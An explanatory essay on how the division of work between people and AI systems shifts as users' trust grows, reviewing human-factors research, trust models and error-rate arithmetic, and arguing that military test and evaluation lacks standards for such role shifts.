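# How Roles Shift Between People and AI Systems as Trust Grows, and Why No Standard Tests for It

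## How work is divided between people and AI systems, and how the division changes

A programmer begins to use an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer through actions such as editing files and running commands. In the first week, she reads and approves every action beforehand. Six months later, she has switched on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking her, for most kinds of action. When a request still appears, she usually clicks "yes" without reading it. She now does different work under the same job title and the same employer rules.

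The programmer is a made-up example, though companies' usage records can partly show how common her behaviour is. An *allocation* is the way doing, checking and deciding are divided between a person and an AI system. A *role shift* is any change in that allocation after the system enters use, whoever causes it and whether anyone records it or not.

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study of how the Department of the Air Force tests AI, describes how a machine may take over more responsibilities from the human as the human's confidence in it grows. The division of work between them will then change continuously. The committee thought that with sufficiently advanced systems, roles could move back and forth from one situation to the next, depending on what each party does best. It wrote that testing must deal with these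 changes, but that "there are presently no clear standards to address them".

The word "them" covers role shifts along with the sensitivity of AI systems to unfamiliar data, their exposure to deliberate attack, and machines that work faster than their operators find comfortable. The committee expected roles to shift but gave no measurements of how far or how fast. Its formal finding on the subject is narrower and firmer: the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for setting and assessing measures of how well people and systems perform together. In 2023, testers had little guidance on how to account for role shifts, though later guidance may have narrowed the gap.

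*Test and evaluation* means collecting data on a system's performance and using it to judge whether the system is fit for use. In Air Force practice, developmental testing compares a system with its technical specification, and operational testing checks whether representative users can accomplish a mission with it under realistic conditions. *Assurance* is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. It rests on argument and on evidence, much of which comes from test and evaluation.

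### Function allocation and levels of automation

Engineers call the decision about who does what *function allocation*. Its usual starting point is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report by ten psychologists that includes a section headed "Division of Responsibility Between Men and Machines". Later readers took from it a list of eleven statements about whether a human or a machine performs a given function better. Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

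Such comparisons soon go out of date. In 1951 the group wrote that computers surpassed human brains at deductive reasoning, but that nobody had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning. They also warned that they could not foresee what machines people would one day build. A division of work based on comparative ability therefore needs revising each time the machine improves, which may be every few months for current AI systems.

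In the report's foreword, the psychologist Morris Viteles also noted that some readers might dispute the claim that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and that designers might therefore do better to give the monitoring to machines as well. The programmer has the opposite arrangement with her agent, which does the work while she monitors it.

A list of this kind assigns each function wholly to one side. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles, where a person and a computer often have to work on the same task, and their ten-step scale allows for degrees. Each step is a *level of automation*, on a range from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. In the version that later writers usually reproduce, the computer only offers options at the lower levels. At level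 five it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level six it gives the person a limited time to object, and at level seven it acts and then informs the person. At level ten it acts without regard to the person. The programmer began at level five on this scale and now works at about level seven for most actions. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the scale.

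*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function has its own scale from manual to fully automatic, so the model shows which part of the work has moved, which a single number does not. What the programmer has to check changes as each function moves to the agent. She might let it read her files and diagnose a fault from the first day, choose the repair in the second month, and only later make the repair unsupervised.

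Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the whole approach in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, which takes its title from the nickname of the 1951 list ("Men are better at, machines are better at"). They object that the method treats work as a stock of interchangeable units, as if a designer could hand one of a person's tasks to a machine and leave the rest of the job unchanged. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative. It transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the more pressing question is how to make people and machines get along together. Parasuraman and colleagues, who proposed the four-function model, had already granted part of this point when they wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

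The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises a 2018 reply by two human factors researchers, David Kaber and Mica Endsley. They argued that levels of automation give a definite meaning to loose words such as "semi-autonomous". Levels also let researchers vary a system's design systematically and measure the effects on people's workload and awareness of the situation. They added that the level can change during use, and that anyone who builds an automated system has to decide how much control to give it, with or without a scale.

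The reply works as a defence of levels as descriptions of a design, because it is hard to test or even discuss a system without stating what it may do on its own. But a level describes what the design permits, and Dekker and Woods were writing about what people do. "The human approves each action" accurately describes both a programmer who studies every request and one who clicks without reading.

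### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust* is a person's expectation that the system will do a task well when the result affects that person. *Reliance* is what the person does, such as delegating a task or accepting an output unchecked. The two often rise and fall together, but not always. The programmer may doubt the agent but still accept its work because a deadline is an hour away, or she may trust it fully but keep checking because her employer insists. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires observing the work or keeping suitable records of it.

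Trustworthiness, in contrast, concerns the system. The 2023 National Academies committee recommended a definition by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, which sets three conditions. When people use the system correctly, it must dependably do well what it is supposed to do, and it must dependably avoid doing undesirable things. The third condition is that the people who are supposed to work with the system will dependably use it correctly. This makes trustworthiness depend partly on how work is divided between people and the system. If correct use of a coding agent includes reading its proposed changes, the agent could meet the third condition in the first week and fail it in the sixth month because people have stopped reading them, even though its code has not changed.

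*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. A user who checks less is not necessarily complacent. Someone who has watched an agent rename files successfully several hundred times has good reason to stop inspecting each one. Problems arise when users carry that confidence over to a different task. The committee expected that continued success in lower-risk tasks would generally give users more confidence in higher-risk ones. But success at renaming files is weak evidence of how the same agent will handle a customer database, even if generalizing this way is natural with a colleague.

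### Three routes to a role shift

Some systems reallocate the work themselves, which researchers call *adaptive automation*. The trigger may be a fixed schedule, a critical event, a drop in the person's performance or a physiological measurement. One example in the 2022 National Academies report is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in US fighter aircraft, which takes over the flight controls when it detects an imminent collision with terrain. According to the report, the system has saved several lives but may increase the risk of complacency. Engineers write down the conditions for a takeover, so testers can examine them and try them out, even when they are complicated.

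In *adaptable automation*, the user changes how work is divided, usually through a setting such as auto-approve. The user chooses when to make the change and can prepare for it. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun found that studies generally favoured this arrangement over adaptive automation on workload, task performance and user preference, although there were few studies. However, a busy user may have no time to change the setting when conditions call for it. Testers at least have a finite number of settings to cover, and software can log each change.

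In the remaining route, the user stops checking without switching anything, and the formal role stays the same. The procedure still requires a human reviewer, the screen still shows a request, and the reviewer still clicks.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on the control of industrial plants, is the classic account of why this happens. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to replace the operator with automation, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Typically the operator must monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation undermines the ability to do either.

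Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Operators will therefore not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long period. The traditional countermeasure was to make them write readings in a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can similarly press an approval button without noticing what they are approving.

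Taking over is even harder, because operators lose manual skills they don't use and find it harder to recall how the plant behaves. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process, but someone who has to intervene suddenly in an automated plant has no time to do this. Bainbridge also identified a problem that practice cannot solve. If a computer makes decisions because human judgement is inadequate for them, it is unclear on what basis a human can judge whether those decisions are acceptable.

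How much of this applies to AI agents is debatable. The half-hour limit comes from people watching for rare visual signals. Reading a proposed change to a program is a more active task, so the same number should not be applied to it. The mechanism seems more general. A long run of acceptable results gives the checker less reason to check, and checking less leaves her with less of the knowledge that checking requires. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the same idea to training, procedures and design, the field's other standard remedies. It uses "irony" to mean a solution that increases the problem it should reduce.

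Roles can also shift back towards people. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. This also departed from the intended division of work, but anyone could have seen the change by looking at the switch.

Testers should be most concerned about lapses in checking, because these leave no comparable trace. A lapse raises the *uncaught error rate*, the share of actions in which the AI errs and the person does not stop or correct it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent errs in four of every hundred actions. If the user catches three of the four, the uncaught error rate is 1 percent. If the same user stops reading, the rate rises to 4 percent, although the agent, its settings and the written procedure have not changed. The approval log will show fewer rejections, but it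 would also show fewer if the agent had improved. A record of how long the user took to respond to each request might help distinguish the two cases. Without one, a tester who works from the design documents and settings will conclude that work is still divided as it was in the original test.

A person remains accountable for work even when she stops checking it. Responsibility for doing a task belongs to whoever carries it out, which can be a machine. Accountability means having to answer for the result, and it normally stays with a person or an organisation. The programmer remains accountable for code that the agent wrote and she did not read. Bainbridge described the operator's job similarly, as "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities that the responsibility demands. An employer who looks only at the formal roles will find a named reviewer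 for every change, and may well take this as evidence that someone checked the code.

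## Models of how trust changes what people hand over

Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have tried to predict when people will hand a task to a machine and when they will take it back. Much of this work used a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice, in which volunteers could run the pumps and the heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The resulting models describe switching between manual and automatic control fairly well, but they are much less useful for understanding lapses in checking.

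### Trust compared with self-confidence

In the basic model, a person tends to hand a job to automation when her trust in it exceeds her confidence in doing the job herself, and tends to keep the job when the reverse is true. She may therefore delegate to a machine she does not trust much because she trusts herself even less. For example, a beginner may hand more work to a coding agent than an expert does, even if both trust the agent equally.

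Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested the idea in four experiments on the simulated plant. Operators rated their trust and self-confidence and chose which controllers to use. Even a brief fault affected trust over several trials. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. The model also included what the operator had done previously, so part of that fit probably reflects habit. In the last experiment, operators looked more often at the controllers they distrusted. This is important for role shifts because it also means that people look less often at what they trust.

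In practice the rule doesn't work equally in both directions. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that when disturbances upset manual control, very few operators switched to automatic. They carried on by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual when the automatic controllers failed, but they had little choice because the faults had made automatic control impossible. These operators kept work too long, whereas the worry about coding agents is that people give it up too easily.

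### How well trust tracks the system

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed this research together with work on trust between people, and described three ways trust can fit or fail to fit a system: calibration, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a system that is right 70 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 99 percent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. If a programmer trusts an agent with a customer database because it renamed files well, her trust has low functional specificity. If an update changes the agent and she still trusts it as she did last month, her trust also has low temporal specificity.

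In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it. Workload, time pressure and the effort of engaging the automation affect whether that intention becomes action. Reliance also affects trust in turn, because what a person relies on determines what she gets to observe. An operator who never uses a controller learns little about it, so her trust has no chance to grow.

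The loop can magnify small differences in trust. Suppose two operators start with almost the same trust in an automated system, but only one trusts it enough to use it. She sees it work and trusts it more, while the other carries on by hand and learns nothing about it. After a few weeks, they divide the work in opposite ways despite having had the same training, so a test that reports their average would not describe either of them.

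Lee and See offered a diagram of influences without numbers. It can explain almost any pattern of trust after the fact, so it is useful for organising findings but hard to refute.

### A model in which reliance controls what the person sees

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the loop into equations. At each step the model updates the operator's belief about how capable the automation is. If she can see its performance, the belief moves part of the way towards the truth:

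new belief = old belief + (true capability − old belief) / *b*₁

The number *b*₁ is 1 for a perfectly clear display and larger for a poor one. If she cannot see the automation's performance, the belief drifts back towards whatever she thought at the start:

new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) / *b*₀

Trust then follows belief with a lag, plus some random noise:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × new belief

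Self-confidence follows the same pattern, but depends on the operator's belief about her manual skill. Her preference for automation is her trust minus her self-confidence. She switches to automatic control when this preference rises above a threshold, and back to manual when it falls below the negative of that threshold.

A small example shows why people react late. Trust and belief both start at 1, self-confidence stays at 0.6, and noise is ignored. The example uses Gao and Lee's values of *b*₁ = 2, *s* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.27. The automation then fails completely, so its true capability drops to 0. Trust falls to 0.75 after one step, 0.50 after two and 0.31 after three. It is already below self-confidence at the second step, but the gap only passes the threshold at the third, so the operator keeps using the failed automation until then.

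Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran the juice plant through a series of four-minute trials, with faults in either the automatic or the manual controls. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in how reliance was distributed across the four experimental conditions. But Gao and Lee chose some of its settings by searching for values that fit these same data, and the fit is sensitive to those settings. The variance explained dropped to 6 percent in one condition with a threshold of zero, and to 4 percent with a threshold of about 0.7. They called for tests on a wider range of tasks and noted that a single number for "capability" is a crude description of a complex system.

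They also separated automation that people can judge without relying on it from automation they can judge only by using it. An air traffic controller can watch how well a radar aid performs even when she ignores its advice, but someone at a photocopier has to use the automatic sorter to see how well it works. In simulations of the second kind, operators who had abandoned faulty automation were slow to return after it recovered, because they couldn't see the improvement while working by hand. This could explain why trust in an automatic pump controller did not fully recover in one of Lee and Moray's experiments.

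In the juice plant, people learn how good the automation is by relying on it, but a user who relies on a coding agent without checking its work learns only that it produced something. The user has to inspect the work to learn how good it is, and the model has no separate option for using the automation and inspecting the result.

### Trust as a running count of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simpler model that needs only the machine's record. It describes a person's trust at any moment with a Beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. Two numbers define the distribution. Alpha (α) grows with good experiences and beta (β) with bad ones, and the expected level of trust is

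α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different weight to β. The weights and the starting values vary from person to person. For most people in the study, the weight for failure was larger, which is consistent with earlier findings that bad experiences change trust more than good ones.

In an invented example, a success has a weight of 1, a failure has a weight of 3, and both numbers start at 2.

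| Event | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| One failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Eighteen more successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |

If the first failure comes after ten successes, this person needs eighteen more to regain the trust she lost. If it comes after a hundred, her trust falls only from 0.98 to 0.95. Regaining all of it would take 153 more successes, but a drop that small may not change what she does.

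Over a long run, trust settles at a level that depends on the machine's reliability and on the two weights. For reliability *r* it is

*r* × success weight / (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight)

With the weights above, trust in a machine that succeeds 90 percent of the time ends up at 0.75. If trust is read as an estimate of reliability, a person who sees every result and follows this rule underestimates the machine.

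Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones and searched the drones' images for threats with help from an imperfect automatic detector. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and reported their trust after each one. Guo and Yang used the first ten trials to estimate the model's settings for each person, then gave it a new trust report every tenth trial. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for adapted versions of two older models, one of them from Lee and Moray's work. The adapted versions used only the machine's performance record as input, so the comparison did not test the older models in their full form.

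The model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust swung widely, and four participants reported almost no trust throughout. It also predicts only a self-reported rating, with no equation for what the person then hands over or stops checking. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, warn about this gap. They cite an experiment in which performance feedback raised people's reported trust without a matching change in behaviour, and argue that designers should aim to calibrate behaviour rather than reported trust. Feedback can also fail to change beliefs, which *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes from cases where beliefs change but reliance does not.

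### Failures that nobody sees

Guo and Yang note that they tested their model with a machine whose reliability stayed constant and a person who learned whether each task had succeeded as soon as it ended. Neither condition holds for someone who has stopped reading an agent's work.

The agent in the earlier example errs in four of every hundred actions. With the weights above, the user's trust settles at 0.89 if she sees every error, and at 0.97 if she notices only one of the four and counts the other three as successes. If the agent gets worse and errs in eight of every hundred actions, but she still notices only one, her trust stays at 0.97. It would have fallen to 0.79 if she had seen all eight. If she notices no errors, her trust climbs towards 1 however often the agent errs.

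Lee and See described this loop in words, writing that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so trust may keep growing even if occasional faults occur. As people monitor less, they see fewer of the faults that could have lowered their trust.

The argument assumes that people count an output they did not examine as a success. In Gao and Lee's equations, a person without information instead drifts back to her initial belief, so a programmer who began warily would become wary again once she stopped checking. Which account is more accurate depends on what people infer when they see no problems. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people using AI agents, gives some support to the pessimistic account, in which they assume success. Its participants caught silent defects more often right after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank when a correct interaction came in between.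 Failures can also surface late, such as when a customer reports a bug, and people may find it hard to connect the report with the approval that let the bug through. Guo and Yang left delayed results to future research.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who, at each step, solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or accept it and verify it. Verifying shows a user the true quality of the answer, while accepting it unchecked gives a weaker signal that is biased towards success. This bias alone did not make checking collapse. A score for overreliance, which weights unverified use by how wrong the answers were, stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 however the users were connected. It rose to about 0.51 when users could see colleagues accepting answers unchecked and found it more attractive to do the same. Making colleagues' verification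 visible reversed the effect.

Biswas presents the simulation as a tool for isolating mechanisms, and did not fit it to records of real users. Its results may be too reassuring about individuals, because its decision rule always leaves some chance that a user will verify. Correct information therefore keeps coming in, whereas a programmer who has switched on auto-approve may go for weeks without any.

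### When checking less is the right choice

Lee and See cite Moray's proposal that operators who check reliable automation only occasionally may be striking the best balance between the effort of monitoring and the chance of a failure. The 2022 National Academies report adds that it can make sense to rely on an AI system that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important. It also cites conflicting results on whether calibrated trust alone improves joint performance.

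Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that a draft contains a defect. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average, with the chance of having missed it decaying exponentially as the search goes on. A defect costs *R* minutes to repair if the checker finds it and *c* minutes if it slips through. Checking pays only when *q* is above a threshold:

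*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

Above the threshold *q*†, the best checking time is κ × ln(*q* / *q*†). In Lijo's example, κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so the threshold is about 0.85 percent. Someone who believes one draft in ten is defective should check for about twelve minutes. If she believes one in a hundred is defective, she should check for less than one minute, and below the threshold she should not check at all.

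So it can be rational for her to stop checking completely. But the formula uses the error rate she believes in, and after she stops, she can't correct that belief from her own work. Lijo calculates that to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below the threshold for stopping, she would need 352 audited drafts of the same kind without a single defect. Drafts she approved without checking do not count. In the worked example of the Beta model, ten successes raised trust to 0.86. The two figures measure different things, but a person who goes by how trust feels could easily stop checking long before the evidence supports it.

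Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer checking AI drafts, so it is still only a prediction about people. When the reviewer was told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. When told the true rate, it tended to check everything or nothing, though under the formula, the amount of checking should change gradually.

All these accounts tie checking closely to trust, but *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) disputes that checking is simply the inverse of trust. People's reliance also varies with how recent and noticeable the last error was, which a stable attitude of trust does not explain. If checking can be a routine, like a pilot's checklist, a person might trust a system highly and still inspect its work every time. None of the fitted models includes such a habit or an employer who enforces it.

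### Machines that adjust the division of work

If software can estimate a person's trust, it can use the estimate to change who does what. The OPTIMo model infers trust from the automation's performance and the person's behaviour, such as their interventions. Other researchers have used brain activity and the electrical response of the skin to classify a person as trusting or distrusting. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) proposes that a robot use Guo and Yang's estimate of its teammate's trust when deciding how to act. *TIP* (2023) extends trust estimation to teams of several people and several robots.

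Software that estimates trust from a machine's performance can only account for unseen failures if it detects them. If it does, it could tell the user, which would help her judgement more than any adjustment behind the scenes. If it doesn't, it will record the same false successes as she does. Guo and Yang's own example is also about restoring trust: a home robot detects an unexpected fall in its owner's trust and acts to win it back. Someone who has stopped checking needs help trusting the machine less, and a product that keeps prompting its users to doubt it may be hard to sell.

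Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose a "ladder of trust" for mixed teams of people and autonomous machines. Each team member has a trust score for every other member, which moves up or down the ladder during a mission. The score has three parts: capability (whether the member can do the job now), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it keeps to the team's goals and to legal and ethical limits). These scores help decide who gets each task. If teammates give the most capable member for a task a low score, the team may do better to give the task to the next most suitable member.

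Baber and colleagues demonstrated the idea with four simulated agents in a maze. The agents had different roles, such as leading the others or collecting tokens, and the researchers scored each role from 0 to 3 on how well it could perform each function. Composite trust rose and fell during the runs as the proposal assumes. No people took part, so the simulation cannot show whether human team members would form such scores or accept the reallocations. Unlike in the fitted models, a machine in this proposal can lose work for breaking a rule even while it succeeds at its task.

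Older forms of adaptive automation do not estimate trust. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes one in which software estimates an operator's mental workload from combined physiological and behavioural data and triggers assistance accordingly. Such a system can relieve someone who is overloaded, but it may not detect that someone has stopped checking, because clicking "yes" without reading takes little effort and the low workload could look like a sign that all is well. A trigger based on performance would catch the lapse only if something else scored the results. Critical-event triggers avoid both problems because they do not depend on the person's state, but they cover only the events that an engineer specified in advance.

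## Why a test result stops applying when roles change

Testers measure how well an AI system performs with particular people, who divide the work with it in a particular way. Someone approves the system based on the result. The users then check the system less over time, for whatever reason, and a different share of errors gets through. Nobody repeats the test because the software hasn't changed, so the approval still rests on a result for the old division of work.

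Each step in this argument holds for some systems and fails for others.

### What a test result covers

A test with users measures people and software together. The 2023 National Academies committee wrote that evaluators judge a human-AI system in operational use by how well its users perform their tasks. One basic sign of success is that people and AI together do better than the people alone, the AI alone or the previous version of the system.

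Singh (2025), in *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, modelled several such combinations for the task of getting a ground vehicle across a minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, and a person or an AI system judges whether it is clear and chooses the route. The AI is faster, but its performance varies greatly with the terrain, while the person's is steadier. In one arrangement, they divide the footage by terrain. In another, the AI can override the person's judgement if it is more confident. A commander could not use a success rate measured under the first arrangement to predict performance once the AI can overrule the person.

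Some test results still apply however roles change. If an image classifier labels 99 percent of a fixed set of pictures correctly without help, it will still do so after its users stop checking its labels. The National Academies committee found that the evaluation tools companies had built for defence customers largely measured the accuracy of models in isolation and did not yet extend to whole systems. A result for a model alone becomes misleading only when someone takes it to describe the model and its users together.

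David Tate, whose definition of trustworthiness the committee adopted, calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. Specifying that an analyst confirms every detection doesn't protect anyone from errors if analysts stop doing so. It may settle who is to blame, since one could argue that the test result was never wrong and the analysts left the approved context. But that argument conflicts with Tate's condition that people will dependably use the system correctly, which requires testers to ask whether analysts will keep confirming detections.

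### How a role shift changes the uncaught error rate

Suppose an AI system errs in a share *e* of its actions. The person reviews a share *r* of all actions and catches a share *d* of the errors in what she reviews. She therefore catches a share *rd* of all errors, and the uncaught error rate is

*e*(1 − *rd*)

The following figures are invented.

| Situation | *e* | *r* | *d* | Uncaught error rate |
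|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the test | 1% | 100% | 80% | 0.20% |
| Months later, same AI | 1% | 40% | 50% | 0.80% |
| Months later, better AI | 0.2% | 40% | 50% | 0.16% |

When the person reviews fewer actions and reads them less carefully, four times as many errors get through, even though the AI is the same. The AI's own error rate would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.25 percent to bring the number that get through back to the tested level. If it has fallen to 0.2 percent, slightly fewer errors get through than in the original test, so checking less can be reasonable.

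A reviewer's lapses matter most when she was catching nearly everything. If she goes from catching 95 percent of errors to 90 percent, the uncaught error rate doubles. If she goes from 20 percent to 15 percent, it rises by only about 6 percent. A weak AI system that depends on a very good reviewer can therefore produce an excellent but fragile test result. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), a guide to testing military AI from the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends "extreme skepticism" toward human oversight proposed as an afterthought to make up for a system's deficiencies.

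### When errors and reviews are not independent

The formula assumes that errors are equally common among the actions the person reviews and the ones she skips. A sensible user will try to review the riskier actions, and if she chooses well, fewer errors get through than the formula predicts. Suppose she reviews 40 percent of actions and catches half the errors in them, as in the middle row of the table. If those actions contain 90 percent of all errors, the uncaught error rate is 0.55 percent instead of 0.8 percent. If they contain only 10 percent of the errors, because she reviews what she understands best and skips the rest, the rate is 0.95 percent. A tester who knows *e*, *r* and *d* but not where the errors fall can say only that the rate is between 0.5 and 1 percent.

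The AI's error and the person's failure to catch it can also have the same cause. If a programmer has misunderstood what a customer wants, an agent may follow her instructions and build the wrong thing, and she may approve it because it matches what she thought the customer wanted. Her ability to catch errors in general is weak evidence that she will catch this one.

The National Academies committee described a similar problem in designs that combine two neural networks. Suppose each network fails once in a thousand cases. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million cases. But if one in ten of the first network's failures has a cause that also makes the second fail, both fail about once in ten thousand cases, a hundred times as often. The committee was writing about machines, so this is only an analogy for a person who checks a machine, but multiplying the two failure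 rates gives the wrong answer for the same reason.

A single cause can also lead to errors for many users. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time across a whole force. If a thousand users of one agent have all stopped reading the same kind of request, the same error can get past all of them.

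When an AI system improves, *d* may fall, because the errors that remain can be harder to spot than the ones it no longer makes. This would make little difference in the last row of the table, where the AI's own error rate is 0.2 percent. The uncaught error rate cannot exceed that, however little the person checks, unless she introduces errors herself.

### The cost of testing every combination

Testers could try to test every arrangement that might arise. Suppose they must show that the uncaught error rate in each one is below 0.2 percent. To show this with 95 percent confidence, they would need about 1,500 independent trials of each arrangement without a single uncaught error. If the true rate were exactly 0.2 percent, the chance of seeing no uncaught error in *n* trials would be 0.998 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent at 1,497 trials.

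Five allocations, three levels of user experience and four kinds of task make 60 combinations, which need about 90,000 trials. Each trial needs a person, because the person's checking is part of what the testers are measuring. At two minutes each, the trials would take 3,000 hours of people's time.

Even that figure holds only if no trial fails. A combination with a true failure rate of 0.16 percent satisfies the limit, but it has only a 9 percent chance of getting through 1,500 trials without a failure. A combination with a true rate of 0.02 percent, a tenth of the limit, would still fail the test about one time in four. If all 60 combinations had that rate, testers should expect about 16 to fail.

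Users also change during the trials. Someone who has completed several hundred trials is no longer a new user, so testers have to keep recruiting beginners. They also need an experienced group who have worked with the system for months, and there may be no such people before release.

Three factors are also too few for many real systems. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, which introduces a testbed for shifting tasks between people and machines, lists nine factors that could affect how to divide the work, including fatigue, workload, trust, doctrine and task complexity. If each had only two values, there would be 512 combinations and testers would need about 770,000 trials. Sparrow and colleagues consider it impossible to test even a representative sample of the situations an advanced autonomous system could meet, partly because nobody knows how often each will occur. They think the number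 of cases grows even faster when people and machines share responsibilities.

Testing the AI without a reviewer can reduce the burden. If it stays below 0.2 percent on each of the four kinds of task, about 6,000 trials cover every allocation in which people only check its work. However, many organisations have a reviewer because the AI would not pass such a test.

Testers can also rely on more than trial counts. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the military fields explosives after analysts have shown that the chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below one in a million or one in ten million, far too low to demonstrate by testing. They propose a similar assurance argument for autonomous systems, based on all the available evidence. Such an argument could allow for role shifts if its writers state how much checking they assume and someone later finds out whether it still happens.

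### Why short trials miss later behaviour

Testers who cannot cover every combination might test the division of work that users will eventually adopt, since it matters most. A short trial probably won't show what that division is. Porter and colleagues note that complacency usually takes time to develop, so "a short operational test with new operators is unlikely to reveal that behavior". They recommend that units work with a system for a long time before formal testing.

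In the earlier example, testers running a trial in the first weeks would correctly measure an uncaught error rate of 0.2 percent, but the rate could still rise to 0.8 percent by the end of the year.

Participants also tend to know that they are in a trial. TWZ's defence news report *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a series of "sprint" exercises that the US Air Force has been running on how AI can support human decisions. Officials praised the results, but the algorithms still produced some bad or nonsensical options that people had to watch for. People testing what an AI system can do will probably watch it closely, so their scrutiny is weak evidence of how carefully a tired crew would check similar proposals after a year in which nearly all had been sound.

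Porter and colleagues criticise two other habits of military testing. Testers usually require participants to use the system, so they cannot observe whether people would choose to rely on it. In the field, crews leave behind, switch off or ignore many pieces of equipment, whatever the official procedure requires. Testers also often limit trials to fairly undemanding scenarios, which may not show whether operators stop monitoring when they have too much to do. A trial can also be too short for operators to get bored.

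The choice of participants also affects the result. For updates to critical systems, the National Academies committee favoured test personnel who had already tested the original version, because they can work quickly and know where it failed. But their job is to look for faults, so they are likely to review more and catch more than ordinary users.

Short trials can also make a system look worse than it will be in use. The committee expected the risks from users' unfamiliarity with AI to decrease with experience, though not to disappear. Suppose the AI errs in 1 percent of actions. A new user reviews every action but catches only 60 percent of the errors, while an experienced user reviews 70 percent of actions and catches 90 percent of the errors in them. The rate of uncaught errors is 0.40 percent for the new user and 0.37 percent for the experienced one. With experience, the user checks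 less but spots errors better, and the two effects nearly cancel out. A tester who sees only the new user cannot know which effect will be larger.

### One-off test phases and frequent updates

The Air Force traditionally finishes developmental testing of a system before starting operational testing. A system goes into service if it passes operational testing and back to development if it fails. A later milestone, full operational capability, marks the end of testing and development. The National Academies committee concluded that this process had worked well for most weapon systems over 70 years but fails for AI.

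The committee's main reason was that AI models need retraining and fresh evaluation as conditions change, and the units that operate them lack the staff and infrastructure to do this. Role shifts are a separate reason, which would apply even if a model were never retrained. Developmental testers can rely on the specification to tell them what the person does. Operational testers watch real people, but typically finish while those people are still fairly new to the system. The habits that determine the rate of uncaught errors may form after both kinds of testing have ended.

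Separate phases also work only if engineers can finish a design before users learn to work with it. Sparrow and colleagues doubt this for advanced autonomous systems, because performance depends on the details of how and when people and machines interact. They found no theory that could guide the design of these interactions, so they want operators, or close substitutes, to take part in experiments early in development. Testing would also have to continue during service, though they think occasional spot checks may be enough. The armed forces already have follow-on operational testing for systems in service, but the National Academies committee found no clear line between initial and follow-on testing for AI. Having such a phase also doesn't ensure that anyone uses it to measure how operators check the system.

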